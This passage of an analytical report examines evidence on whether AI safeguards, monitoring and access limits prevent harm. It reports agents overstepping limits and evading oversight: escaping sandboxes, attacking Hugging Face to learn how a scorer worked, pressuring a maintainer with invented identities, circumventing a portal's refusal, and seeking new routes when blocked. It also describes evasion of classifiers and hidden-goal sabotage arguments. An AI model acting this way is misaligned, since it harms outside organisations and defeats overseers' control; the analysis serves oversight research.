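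Open models help defenders as well as attackers, which further complicates the comparison. The AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open release, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. If Delangue is right, defenders have offset part of the danger, and the intrinsic hazard could be higher than the quiet record suggests.

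Limited capability is the most convincing of these replies, because several independent testers have measured the gap between open and closed models, but it weakens as that gap narrows. Each time open models catch up with an older closed model and a long period passes without a catastrophe, the case for crediting safeguards at that level of capability becomes weaker. This test is risky, because nobody can recall an open model that turns out to be dangerous.

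### Grok and the sexualized images

A harm that happens thousands of times an hour is much easier to study. From late December 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on his social network X, produced and publicly posted large numbers of sexualized images at users' request, many of them altered photographs of real people.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days. An AI tool classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualized, which implies about 3 million overall. The New York Times's figure was lower, at least 1.8 million, partly because it covered nine days and counted only images of women. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives both counts.

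CCDH's sample is so large that chance would change its 65% figure by less than one percentage point, though classifier errors could change it more. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that CCDH did not examine users' prompts, so its total mixes altered photographs with images of invented people. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, calls all 3 million non-consensual, which CCDH's method cannot establish. The entry's figure of 23,000 images likely to show children corresponds to only about 100 images in the sample.

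No one has published a comparable count for the other large chatbots, partly because they answer users privately. The closest available comparison is with websites that specialise in such images. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, told Bloomberg that Grok produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "undressing" images an hour over 24 hours in early January 2026, while the five other leading sites averaged 79 an hour. Even if each of the five produced 79, their combined output was about a seventeenth of Grok's.

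That gap overstates the effect of weak safeguards, because Grok was built into a social network. Anyone could reply to a stranger's photograph with a request and everyone could see the result, which probably encouraged imitation. In January, Reuters reporters came closer to isolating the effect of safeguards by giving similar requests to several chatbots and telling them that the people in the photographs had not consented. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined every request, while Grok complied with 45 of 55 in the first round.

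xAI restricted Grok in two steps. On 9 January it limited the editing of existing images to paying users, and five days later X restricted Grok's ability to undress real people. The large counts end at about the time of the first restriction, so they cannot show how far output fell. Reuters found that Grok's public account had stopped producing images on the earlier scale, but the chatbot still complied with 29 of 43 requests when reporters approached it directly late in the month. The fall from 82% to 67% is small enough to be chance. The restrictions seem to have worked on public posts and to have done little elsewhere.

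The evidence that safeguards mattered is good here because the harm was frequent, visible and immediate. At CCDH's estimate of more than 11,000 images an hour, the effect of a restriction that halved the output would have been visible within the first hour. Evidence would accumulate much more slowly for a safeguard that halved the yearly risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be 35% with the safeguard and 11% without it, so a decade without one would favour the safeguard by only about three to one.

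Grok's answer was itself the harmful image, and anyone could trace it to Grok. A dangerous answer about a virus does no harm until someone obtains materials, does laboratory work and releases the result, and the model's developer sees none of those steps. Making a sexualized image also takes only a one-sentence prompt and no skill, and far more people want to do it than want to kill thousands. The Grok episode is strong evidence that people misuse a poorly protected model in enormous numbers when misuse is easy, but it helps little in estimating how many would attempt, or achieve, something catastrophic.

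### GPT-2 and the missing misuse

Staged release allows a comparison over time, because access to a capability widens in steps. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 and published a small version, but withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce misleading news, spam and impersonations. It released two intermediate versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

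At that point OpenAI reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse, only some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing. Its detection software recognised about 95% of the full model's output, a rate OpenAI considered too low to rely on without other methods.

Critics of staged release could say that OpenAI had withheld a harmless model, and they had better evidence than its supporters, because the predicted harm still did not become apparent after the safeguard ended. Supporters could say that the delay had worked, since researchers had used the nine months to study detection and no wave of fake news had appeared. But Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University had published their own version of the full model in August 2019, so a model that size had been public for more than two months when OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse.

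The lack of evidence of misuse showed less than it seemed to, however, because readers can't easily tell what wrote a machine-written spam message, whereas Grok's images appeared under Grok's name. Some misuse could have gone unnoticed both before and after November. But a large effect would probably have been visible, and the most likely explanation for the lack of evidence is that GPT-2 was too weak to be worth misusing.

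### Mythos Preview's head start

*Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) recounts that Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release. Anthropic describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without human help. The company gave the model to trusted defenders through Project Glasswing so they could find flaws before attackers had similar tools.

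Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That figure counts discoveries, not repairs. A flaw remains open to attack until someone writes a repair and users install it, and the programmer jyn, in *A year to fix security*, calls this last step the hard part. FoxxeLabs' *Mozilla's 271-Vulnerability Fix* reports that Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in Firefox 150 after finding them with an early version of Mythos Preview.

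Those repairs did not make Firefox safe from the next model. GLM-5.3 broke into six releases that came out between 17 September and 26 October, each time working from repairs that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. For the most recent releases it also used an unpublished flaw, which Mozilla repaired on 27 October. A programme that produces thousands of repairs can therefore help attackers find the flaws being repaired, unless developers keep the repairs private or deliver them quickly. Ament and colleagues spent about as much on similar attacks on Google's Chrome, and none succeeded.

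Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without models like Mythos Preview. To the extent that this is true, Glasswing deserves less credit, and attackers could also have found some of the bugs during the delay.

The length of the head start depends on which later model counts as comparable:

- In the same month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. AISI concluded that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.
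- In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* calls the first public model in the Mythos class. Anthropic soon suspended it worldwide after the US government blocked foreign access, as South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* explains.
- In August Z.ai released GLM-5.3. It produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests, against 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*.

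Only GLM-5.3 put the capability beyond any developer's control, so August is the most useful end date, which gives defenders about four months. The difference between 50 and 56 successes could easily be chance. CAISI's estimate of a four-month lag also places GLM-5.3 near the level of April. Barry's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag places it at the level of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. If Barry is right, defenders still had some of their head start in October.

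A government order limited the availability of Fable 5, a capable model, for part of the period, which further complicates the comparison. The absence of a catastrophe that summer could be partly due to this binding limit as well as to Anthropic's choice. GLM-5.3 also had a short staged release, because Z.ai delayed it by two weeks for more safety testing.

No catastrophe followed GLM-5.3's release in the months for which evidence is available, and people have again drawn opposite lessons. In June, Amodei cited Mythos Preview as proof that advanced models carry real risks and that the law should require testing. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to restricted access. According to Baptista and Chen, the company argued that open-source developers and smaller security teams should have advanced defensive tools too. Z.ai claims that its models have found more than 2,400 flaws. If so, wide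 access also leads to repairs, and delaying access for small teams harms security.

### Astra's unfinished comparison

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations on 3 September 2026 and said that paying ChatGPT users would get it within days. For most of Astra's abilities, that delay was too short to study, but OpenAI has restricted its hacking abilities for longer. The public version refuses advanced requests for help with hacking, and OpenAI reserves the full hacking abilities for a small group of testers. Its Daybreak programme gives defenders early access to advanced models, much as Glasswing does.

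AISI found that Astra sometimes attacked out-of-scope targets when its classifiers were off, which is a reason for such a restriction but does not measure the benefit. There seems to be no public count, comparable to Mozilla's 271, of what Daybreak's users repaired with Astra in its first weeks.

Another closed model caught up quickly. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, announced on 30 September, completed all 12 attack scenarios that Irregular gave it. Open-weight models were still well behind. In August, Kimi K3 had become the first open-weight model to complete any of Irregular's scenarios, and by October GLM-5.3 had completed three of 13. A before-and-after comparison for Astra needs a period in which attackers have the same capability without safeguards, and that period had not begun by October.

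### Evidence that a delay prevented harm

A delay reduces harm only if people use the time. To judge the delay for Mythos Preview, we first need to know how many of the 10,000 flaws developers had repaired, and how many users had installed the repairs, before GLM-5.3 came out. If defenders found a flaw in May but most users still had it in September, the delay did not protect those users from it.

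Researchers could then test whether GLM-5.3 could have exploited the repaired flaws by giving it the software versions that people were using in early April and counting how many of those flaws it can find and exploit. Each success would identify an attack that early repair had made impossible for users who had updated. The researchers would need to make sure that GLM-5.3's training data did not include the repairs. In one of Irregular's tests, which used flaws planted in open-source software, memorized code contributed to about 80% of GLM-5.3's successful runs.

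This would show which attacks had become impossible, but not how many of them attackers would have carried out. To estimate that, investigators would need to compare real attacks on software that Glasswing covered with attacks on software that it did not. Suppose attackers exploited 10 flaws a month in each group before August, then 12 in the covered group and 18 in the other afterwards. The number rose by 2 in the covered group and by 8 in the other, so the early repairs prevented the exploitation of an estimated 6 flaws a month.

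The estimate assumes that both groups would have seen the same increase without Glasswing. That may be false, because Glasswing concentrated on critical software, which attackers probably find more attractive. If so, the true benefit would be larger than 6. It would be smaller than 6 if attackers moved from repaired to unrepaired software, because that would lower one group's number and raise the other's. Investigators could check for this by looking at the total across both groups.

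An overall rise in attacks would not show whether the delay helped, because Glasswing could still have prevented a larger rise. In April Chmura predicted that attackers would exploit more known but unrepaired flaws in the following months, even though Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from general sale. The clearest evidence that the delay did not help would be an equal increase in attacks on software covered by Glasswing and on other software, combined with a finding that GLM-5.3 could exploit few of the flaws that defenders had repaired.

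## Monitoring logs and reports of blocked misuse

Developers' monitoring records show what people try to do with guarded models in real use, which laboratory tests cannot show. The records should contain few misuse attempts by capable people if the intrinsic hazard is low, but should show such attempts being blocked if the safeguards work.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic selected notable or new cases, so they do not show how common misuse is. The people involved used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no misuse of its stronger Fable and Mythos models, apart from one case of illicit distillation (covertly training another model on Claude's answers). The stronger models have stricter safeguards, but the Mythos models also have far fewer users,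 and either could explain why Anthropic found so little misuse.

### Five biology cases

In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. The applicants wanted to find mutations that enhance the virus, engineer them into it, and select the most harmful variants in live animals. This kind of work, called gain-of-function research, can help people design vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute.

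Anthropic's investigators linked the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer Claude. The platform disguised the origin of its traffic and used a service that kept no record of conversations. Its developers had also built a fallback to a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks, but the operator regained access within days. The platform's developer then changed the service to send biology requests to more permissive models, and wrote a test that failed if a forbidden request reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the developer had described the task as reducing unnecessary refusals. Later documents from the chikungunya project described the changes to the virus as a loss of function, and Claude helped edit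 them.

The classifier therefore stopped Claude from helping with the application, but the platform moved such requests to another company's model and the research continued. Anthropic does not report how useful the other model's answers were or whether the applicants got their grant.

The earlier displacement calculation assumed that attackers found half the blocked help elsewhere. On this platform, software automatically forwarded refused requests to another model, so nearly all of them could have ended up there. How much help the scientists recovered depended on how good that model was at virology.

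Another case concerned avian influenza, which has killed about half of the people with confirmed infections but does not spread efficiently between people. A researcher in a country without official access to Claude exchanged thousands of messages with it over several weeks while planning experiments on how the virus adapts to mammals. The plan included introducing mutations associated with airborne spread and testing the results in animals. The data suggested that the researcher's group probably had samples of the virus.

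All the exchanges took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic attributes this to the classifiers on its stronger models, which block such work. It judges that Claude gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, and much less help than a stronger model would have given. If Anthropic is right, the safeguards moved the researcher to a weaker model, and their benefit was the resulting reduction in help.

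However, the published account does not mention a blocked request to a stronger model in this case. The researcher may have tried a stronger model and given up, or may have chosen the cheaper models from the start. Anthropic also made the uplift estimate itself, and outsiders cannot read the messages.

Claude Opus 5, a more capable model, gave much more help in a case involving orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. A customer of an unauthorised reseller used it to draft a complete grant application, including the central hypothesis, experiments and doses, in about an hour. The project aimed to weaken a virus by deleting a gene, so the classifiers did not block it. But knowing which gene disables an immune defence is also useful to someone who wants to preserve or strengthen that gene. Anthropic's ban came after Claude had written the application, so it could only prevent further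 help.

The remaining cases involved venoms and toxins. One researcher used Claude to build a catalogue of venom molecules and software to optimise them, saying the aim was to find painkillers and other medicines. The catalogue also included molecules that cause paralysis. A second researcher redesigned several toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to describe some of them vaguely in progress reports.

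The classifiers let most of this work through by design, because Anthropic built them to keep novices from making known weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic banned both accounts in May 2026, but on the ground that the researchers were in unsupported regions. The bans did not undo the help Claude had already given. Nobody outside the programmes can tell whether the researchers wanted medicines, weapons or both, and the researchers themselves may not have known what their institutions intended. Anthropic notes that most of the thousands of scientists in the Soviet biological weapons programme believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

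These cases count against the version of the low-hazard explanation in which nobody with a laboratory and the necessary training wants AI help with dangerous biology. But they are not five averted attacks, since Anthropic does not claim the scientists intended harm and says the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat made worse by Claude. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

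### Harm before the ban

In the hacking cases, intent is clearer and the safeguards often acted too late. One group, whose methods and targets match those of Russian state espionage, used Claude throughout its operations against more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It stole mail records from at least eight organisations and over 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. When security software detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until it was no longer detected.

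Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion network took more than a terabyte of data from one technology company. They also broke into a software provider and extracted data on about 200 of its customers. A lone French-speaking activist attacked 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations, and broke into at least 14 of them. The activist then published a search engine that let users look up, by name, people affiliated with a political movement.

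Anthropic ended its part in these operations, but the victims had already lost their data. Speed is the main difficulty. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen access token to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A ban several days later cannot prevent such a theft, but a classifier that blocks the request could. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since added real-time blocking of prohibited hacking requests to its most capable models.

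A ban can still protect later victims, but how many depends on how long it keeps the attacker away. The activist's campaign averaged one successful break-in roughly every two days for about a month. At that rate, a month without access to any comparable model would prevent about 14 break-ins, while three days without access, similar to the interruption of the chikungunya platform, would prevent one or two. A short interruption is plausible because the activist used API keys (credentials that let software use Claude) stolen from Anthropic's customers and had built a scanner to find more.

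The effects of safeguards and luck are hard to separate in a case from northern Yemen. A group there used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket and was also developing longer-range missiles. The safeguards blocked many of its requests, but it got other help by hiding its purpose and splitting the work between sessions. The group test-fired a guided rocket and returned to Claude within hours to ask why the test had apparently failed. The blocked requests may have contributed to the failure, or the engineers may have made a mistake. Anthropic then banned the accounts, but the group had already built simulation tools that work without Claude.

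Some operators also have their own models. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes a surveillance system that also ran on local models, so Anthropic's ban did not affect the system already in use. Banning such a user removes whatever advantage Claude had over the local model.

Propaganda provides a clearer example of the preparedness paradox. Anthropic found that most of the political content in its cases attracted little real engagement, and says it stopped several operations before they could build an audience. But many influence operations might fail anyway. A French advertising agency had published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites before Anthropic's ban, and most had attracted few readers, which makes it harder to credit the ban with preventing a large effect. The operations with the widest reach used state radio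 and television, where a ban by Anthropic could stop the writing but not the broadcasts.

In one operation, a Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released. The group tried more than a dozen routes, and Anthropic says none worked. This is better evidence that restricting access works than an absence of known misuse would be, because a capable group made a determined attempt, but it covers only the attempt that Anthropic found.

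### The banned accounts

Guru and colleagues at Anthropic looked for patterns in 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They compared each account's activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, and recorded 13,873 observations.

About 67% of the 832 banned users had sought help developing malware. Only 54 (6.5%) had used Claude for lateral movement, or spreading from one compromised computer to others on the same network. Most of the recorded activity was therefore preparation for an attack. A ban at that stage can prevent harm if the user still needs Claude, but not if the malware is already finished. The study does not follow users after their bans, so it cannot show how many went on to attack someone.

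Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's threat profile, Claude's contribution, and the actual or potential damage. They added the three components instead of multiplying them, so an account could score highly even without a known victim. The scores show which accounts deserve attention, but the researchers state that the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

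The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues think that attackers were moving to more dangerous uses, but concede that better detection may explain part of the rise. For better detection to explain the whole rise, Anthropic would have had to become about 2.5 times better at finding and documenting the riskier accounts relative to the low-risk ones. That is a large improvement for half a year, but the published data cannot rule it out.

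The sample could also be misleading because it contains only accounts that Anthropic detected, banned and knew enough about to classify. Users who hid their work well, or who used a service that keeps no records, are less likely to be in it. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring, and concludes that the data probably understate what the most capable attackers do.

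Records from other developers would help correct for this, but they cover some kinds of misuse better than others. OpenAI has warned about distillation since early 2025, and Google published a tracker of such attacks in 2026, so outsiders can compare several companies' accounts of it. For biology, Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no company had previously published evidence that its platform may have been misused for weapons development. Without comparable cases from the developer of the more permissive model, nobody can measure the displacement in the chikungunya case.

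### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can corroborate some of Anthropic's cases. Microsoft had already described the technique that the suspected Russian spies used to attack guests through hotel Wi-Fi. A tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and the project independently confirmed the identities of those involved. Hacking victims also have their own records of what happened.

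The biology cases are much harder to verify because Anthropic withheld the institutions' names, the countries and many of the research details, partly to protect scientists who may have done nothing wrong. That is a good reason for secrecy, but readers must rely on Anthropic's description of both the danger and the help Claude gave.

Anthropic also has commercial reasons to care about how the public sees its safeguards. WDBO (2026) notes that the company planned to sell shares to the public that autumn, and that the September cases appeared two days after one of its researchers resigned over the industry's conduct. The timing does not show that Anthropic selected misleading cases, and several are unflattering, such as one in which Claude helped with software to avoid Claude's own safeguards.

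An error Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 gives a better idea of how much monitoring can miss. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the biology classifiers did not run on the company's human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people vetted by outside firms used these platforms to chat with models and rate their answers. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so nobody reviewed the conversations at the time.

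The gap created an unplanned comparison group of people using models without classifiers. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the 133 million exchanges, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the models. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the 378. They found a handful of conversations with possible dual uses but no clearly concerning misuse.

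Finding no misusers among 50,000 people supports the view that dangerous misuse is rare among ordinary users. But by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 6 in 100,000, even if the search would have found every misuser. At that rate, there would be 6,000 misusers among 100 million users. The evidence is also limited because the contractors were not typical users and most of their conversations were short.

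The search was weakest among the test transcripts, where a real attacker might have hidden. Anthropic acknowledges that, before April 2026, an attacker could probably have got a job testing models for one of the firms. If five of the 378 test transcripts had contained real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about 66% of the time.

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, but says the discovery points to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". In February, before it knew about the gap, it assessed the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low". It has since raised that assessment to "low".

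### Deployment experience as a premise

Developers also use their records in formal arguments that new models are safe. In its *Risk Report* of February 2026, Anthropic considers whether Claude Opus 4.6 might have a persistent hidden goal that could lead it to sabotage the company's research or security. Part of the answer, under the heading "Experience with prior models", is an argument in four steps:

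1. People had used earlier models, including Opus 4.5, widely and sometimes for important work.
2. If one of those models had consistently pursued a hidden harmful goal, someone would probably have seen warning signs.
3. Nobody saw such signs.
4. Opus 4.6 is similar to Opus 4.5 in training and capability, so it is also unlikely to have such a goal.

This is a better use of a record without warning signs than inferring safety from the absence of a catastrophe. A model with a persistent harmful goal would have many chances to reveal it, so warning signs should appear long before any disaster. Anthropic also combines this argument with tests of the new model and evidence that the model could not hide such a goal from those tests.

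The argument's strength depends mainly on the second step. For example, suppose there was a 10% chance before deployment that the earlier model had a hidden goal, and that a harmless model would never produce a false warning.

| Chance that a hidden goal would have produced a visible warning | Chance of a hidden goal after no warning |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 9.1% |

The lack of recorded incidents reduces the estimate ninefold when visibility is good, but barely changes it when visibility is poor. Whether anyone examined the right conversations matters more than how many conversations there were.

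Later events give reason to doubt that visibility was good. Anthropic did not notice for months that it had stopped logging the contractors' conversations, although that gap affected monitoring for biological misuse, not sabotage. Rep. Casar's office also notes in a letter that Anthropic took about three months to discover that its models had attacked outside organisations during tests. It began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and Casar sees no sign that Anthropic's own systems would have caught the attacks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also questions whether the company would notice if something went wrong, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026).

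Both failures lower the probability in the second step, because a company that misses actual attacks for three months could also miss subtler signs. Neither failure shows that any model had a persistent hidden goal. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing the recent incidents.

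The third step depends on what counts as a warning. Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic saw it send unauthorised emails in rare cases and collect login credentials aggressively. Anthropic interpreted this as excessive eagerness to finish tasks, since the model had not tried to hide its actions from monitors that could read its reasoning. That interpretation is reasonable, but the third step would be more convincing if Anthropic had said in advance what it would treat as evidence of a hidden goal.

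Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently cautious model might behave well for months to avoid being caught. It considers this very unlikely at current capability levels, because less cautious models should have failed visibly first. It also warns that this argument cannot show that all its future models will be safe, because it works only when the earlier model is similar to the new one and not dramatically less capable.

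That condition became harder to meet within two months. Anthropic (2026) again included a section on experience with prior models in its April risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. But Mythos Preview was a large advance on Opus 4.6, so Opus 4.6's record was weaker evidence about Mythos Preview than Opus 4.5's record had been about Opus 4.6. In its earlier pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) had excluded most evidence from the deployment of Claude Opus 4 so that the analysis could apply more easily to later models.

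### What an auditor would need to see

METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, has already reviewed Anthropic's February assessment of the risks from automated research, using non-public material. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the assessment did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR (2026) published its original review alongside an updated one and explained the differences, so readers can see what changed after Anthropic's response.

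That review did not cover the sabotage argument or the records of blocked misuse. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the August assessment, but had not done so when The Next Web covered the assessment. Anthropic had instead used a Claude model with access to internal messages, documents and code to check the draft. Anthropic published the model's criticism that one section was more reassuring than the full record justified. But this was not an independent audit, because Anthropic had trained the model.

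To judge how much harm monitoring averts, an auditor would need more than the cases a developer chooses to publish:

| Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Does monitoring cover all use? | A list of every route to the models, including those exempt from classifiers or logging |
| How much misuse does it miss? | Random samples of conversations that raised no alarm |
| Did the developer act before the harm? | The times of the first harmful request, the first alert, the ban and any known damage |
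| Did the user return? | Links between banned accounts and later ones |
| Are the published cases typical? | A list of all investigations, with the reasons for publishing or withholding each one |

Random samples alone would work poorly for very rare misuse. An auditor could also use capture-recapture, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose a classifier finds 200 malicious accounts and human investigators, working separately, find 100, including 40 that the classifier also found. This overlap suggests that the classifier catches 40% of malicious accounts, so the estimated total is 500. Together they found 260 different accounts, which leaves an estimated 240 undetected. The true number would be higher if the same skilled users evaded both methods.

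If a service keeps no records for the auditor to sample, the auditor could instead create test accounts that imitate misuse and count how many the developer catches. The developer's investigators would have to be unaware of the test, and the accounts would need to copy real attackers' methods, such as splitting a project across sessions.

Measuring displacement would require records from more than one company. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic shared its findings with the other affected developers, so companies already exchange some information. An auditor with access to these companies' records could identify which model answered a request that Claude had refused. Biologists could then compare that answer with what Claude would have provided without safeguards.

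## Incidents where limits on agents were missing or failed

In 2026 AI agents attacked several real organisations during training or evaluation by developers or outside testers. Nobody had asked the agents to attack those targets, and the damage was mostly small. The incidents are mainly evidence about agent permissions. The harm suggests that a missing limit matters, or shows that an existing one was not enough. If an outsider noticed an incident first, that is also evidence of weak monitoring by the developer.

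### Limits that were missing

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which seven models attempted a simulated hacking challenge 122 times. AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, as it did in its tests of Astra. It also had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people online. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

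One limit was in place, a sandbox that separated the agents from AISI's other systems. No agent tried to break out of it, so the test provides no evidence of how strong it was.

Anthropic's tests lacked a limit by accident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking exercises that it ran with the security firm Irregular. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models had their usual safety training but not the classifiers and monitoring that protect the public versions. Three models broke into real systems:

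- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. It then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

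Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the machines had been offline as intended. It also tested how other safeguards would have handled the first three cases. Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three, and the classifiers that screen autonomous actions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would have blocked two. If so, either network isolation or Fable 5's classifiers would have been enough alone. But a test on old records doesn't show whether a model would stop after being blocked or look for another route.

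### Limits that failed

Before the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had cut its agents off from the internet and from one another, and both limits failed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents escaped their sandbox by combining previously unknown flaws in a service they were allowed to use. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The three investigators, from METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, so the counts are approximate.

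METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test's automated scorer worked. They were trying to get around a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Hugging Face said the agents accessed only five datasets of customer content (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*). California claims in its lawsuit that the company's security team spent two weeks dealing with the consequences (Volny.cz, *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*). The agents also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

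OpenAI had also not given these agents the instructions, supporting software and classifiers that it uses in its products, and it was not running its chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It has since estimated, from tests based on the same evaluation, that ChatGPT's software and instructions could reduce the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. OpenAI also says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

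Both estimates are OpenAI's own, and METR did not check them. OpenAI had improved its monitors during the investigation using what it learned about this incident, so the monitors may do worse on new kinds of behaviour. Even a 100-fold reduction would leave a few dangerous agents when a developer launches tens of thousands, as OpenAI did. Those few might have achieved much less, because METR found that the agents reached some milestones only by working together.

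Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent got around a limit set by a Medicare statistics portal, which had refused it certain information. The agent, which was researching public spending on medicine in Australia, had internet access but lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It read non-public statistics and the names of internal files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. The deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", though the agency that runs the portal took it offline.

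The portal was outdated, so the breach is weak evidence about well-maintained defences. It is better evidence about agents' permissions, because the agent's task had nothing to do with hacking. A developer that gives an agent internet access for ordinary research cannot assume it will stop whenever a system denies it access.

Later incidents tested new or strengthened limits. California's lawsuit, filed on 16 November, alleges that an OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox during a training run on 20 September and used an outside chatbot. By then OpenAI had paused some training and introduced what it called security hardening. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours because nothing stopped it automatically. If that is right, the sandbox failed, and the monitoring worked but could not stop the agent. No court has tested these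 claims, and OpenAI rejects the lawsuit as presented.

In October, the research company Trajectory Labs told agents to find official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and never to give up. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a second-hand account, reports that about 40 agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, which runs the mathematics test. The researchers moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, but some agents found the real one again. When they blocked direct access, the agents tried other routes.

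Over three hours, Epoch AI recorded more than 200 attempts by agents to reach its grading logs. Trajectory Labs says the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this. The agents' instructions were extreme, so the case is a poor guide to normal use, but it shows that blocking one route may only lead an agent to try another.

### Who noticed

| Incident | First to notice | Time until the developer or tester knew |
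|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September training run (alleged) | OpenAI's monitoring | Minutes |
| AISI's hacking test | AISI's security monitoring | 3 days |
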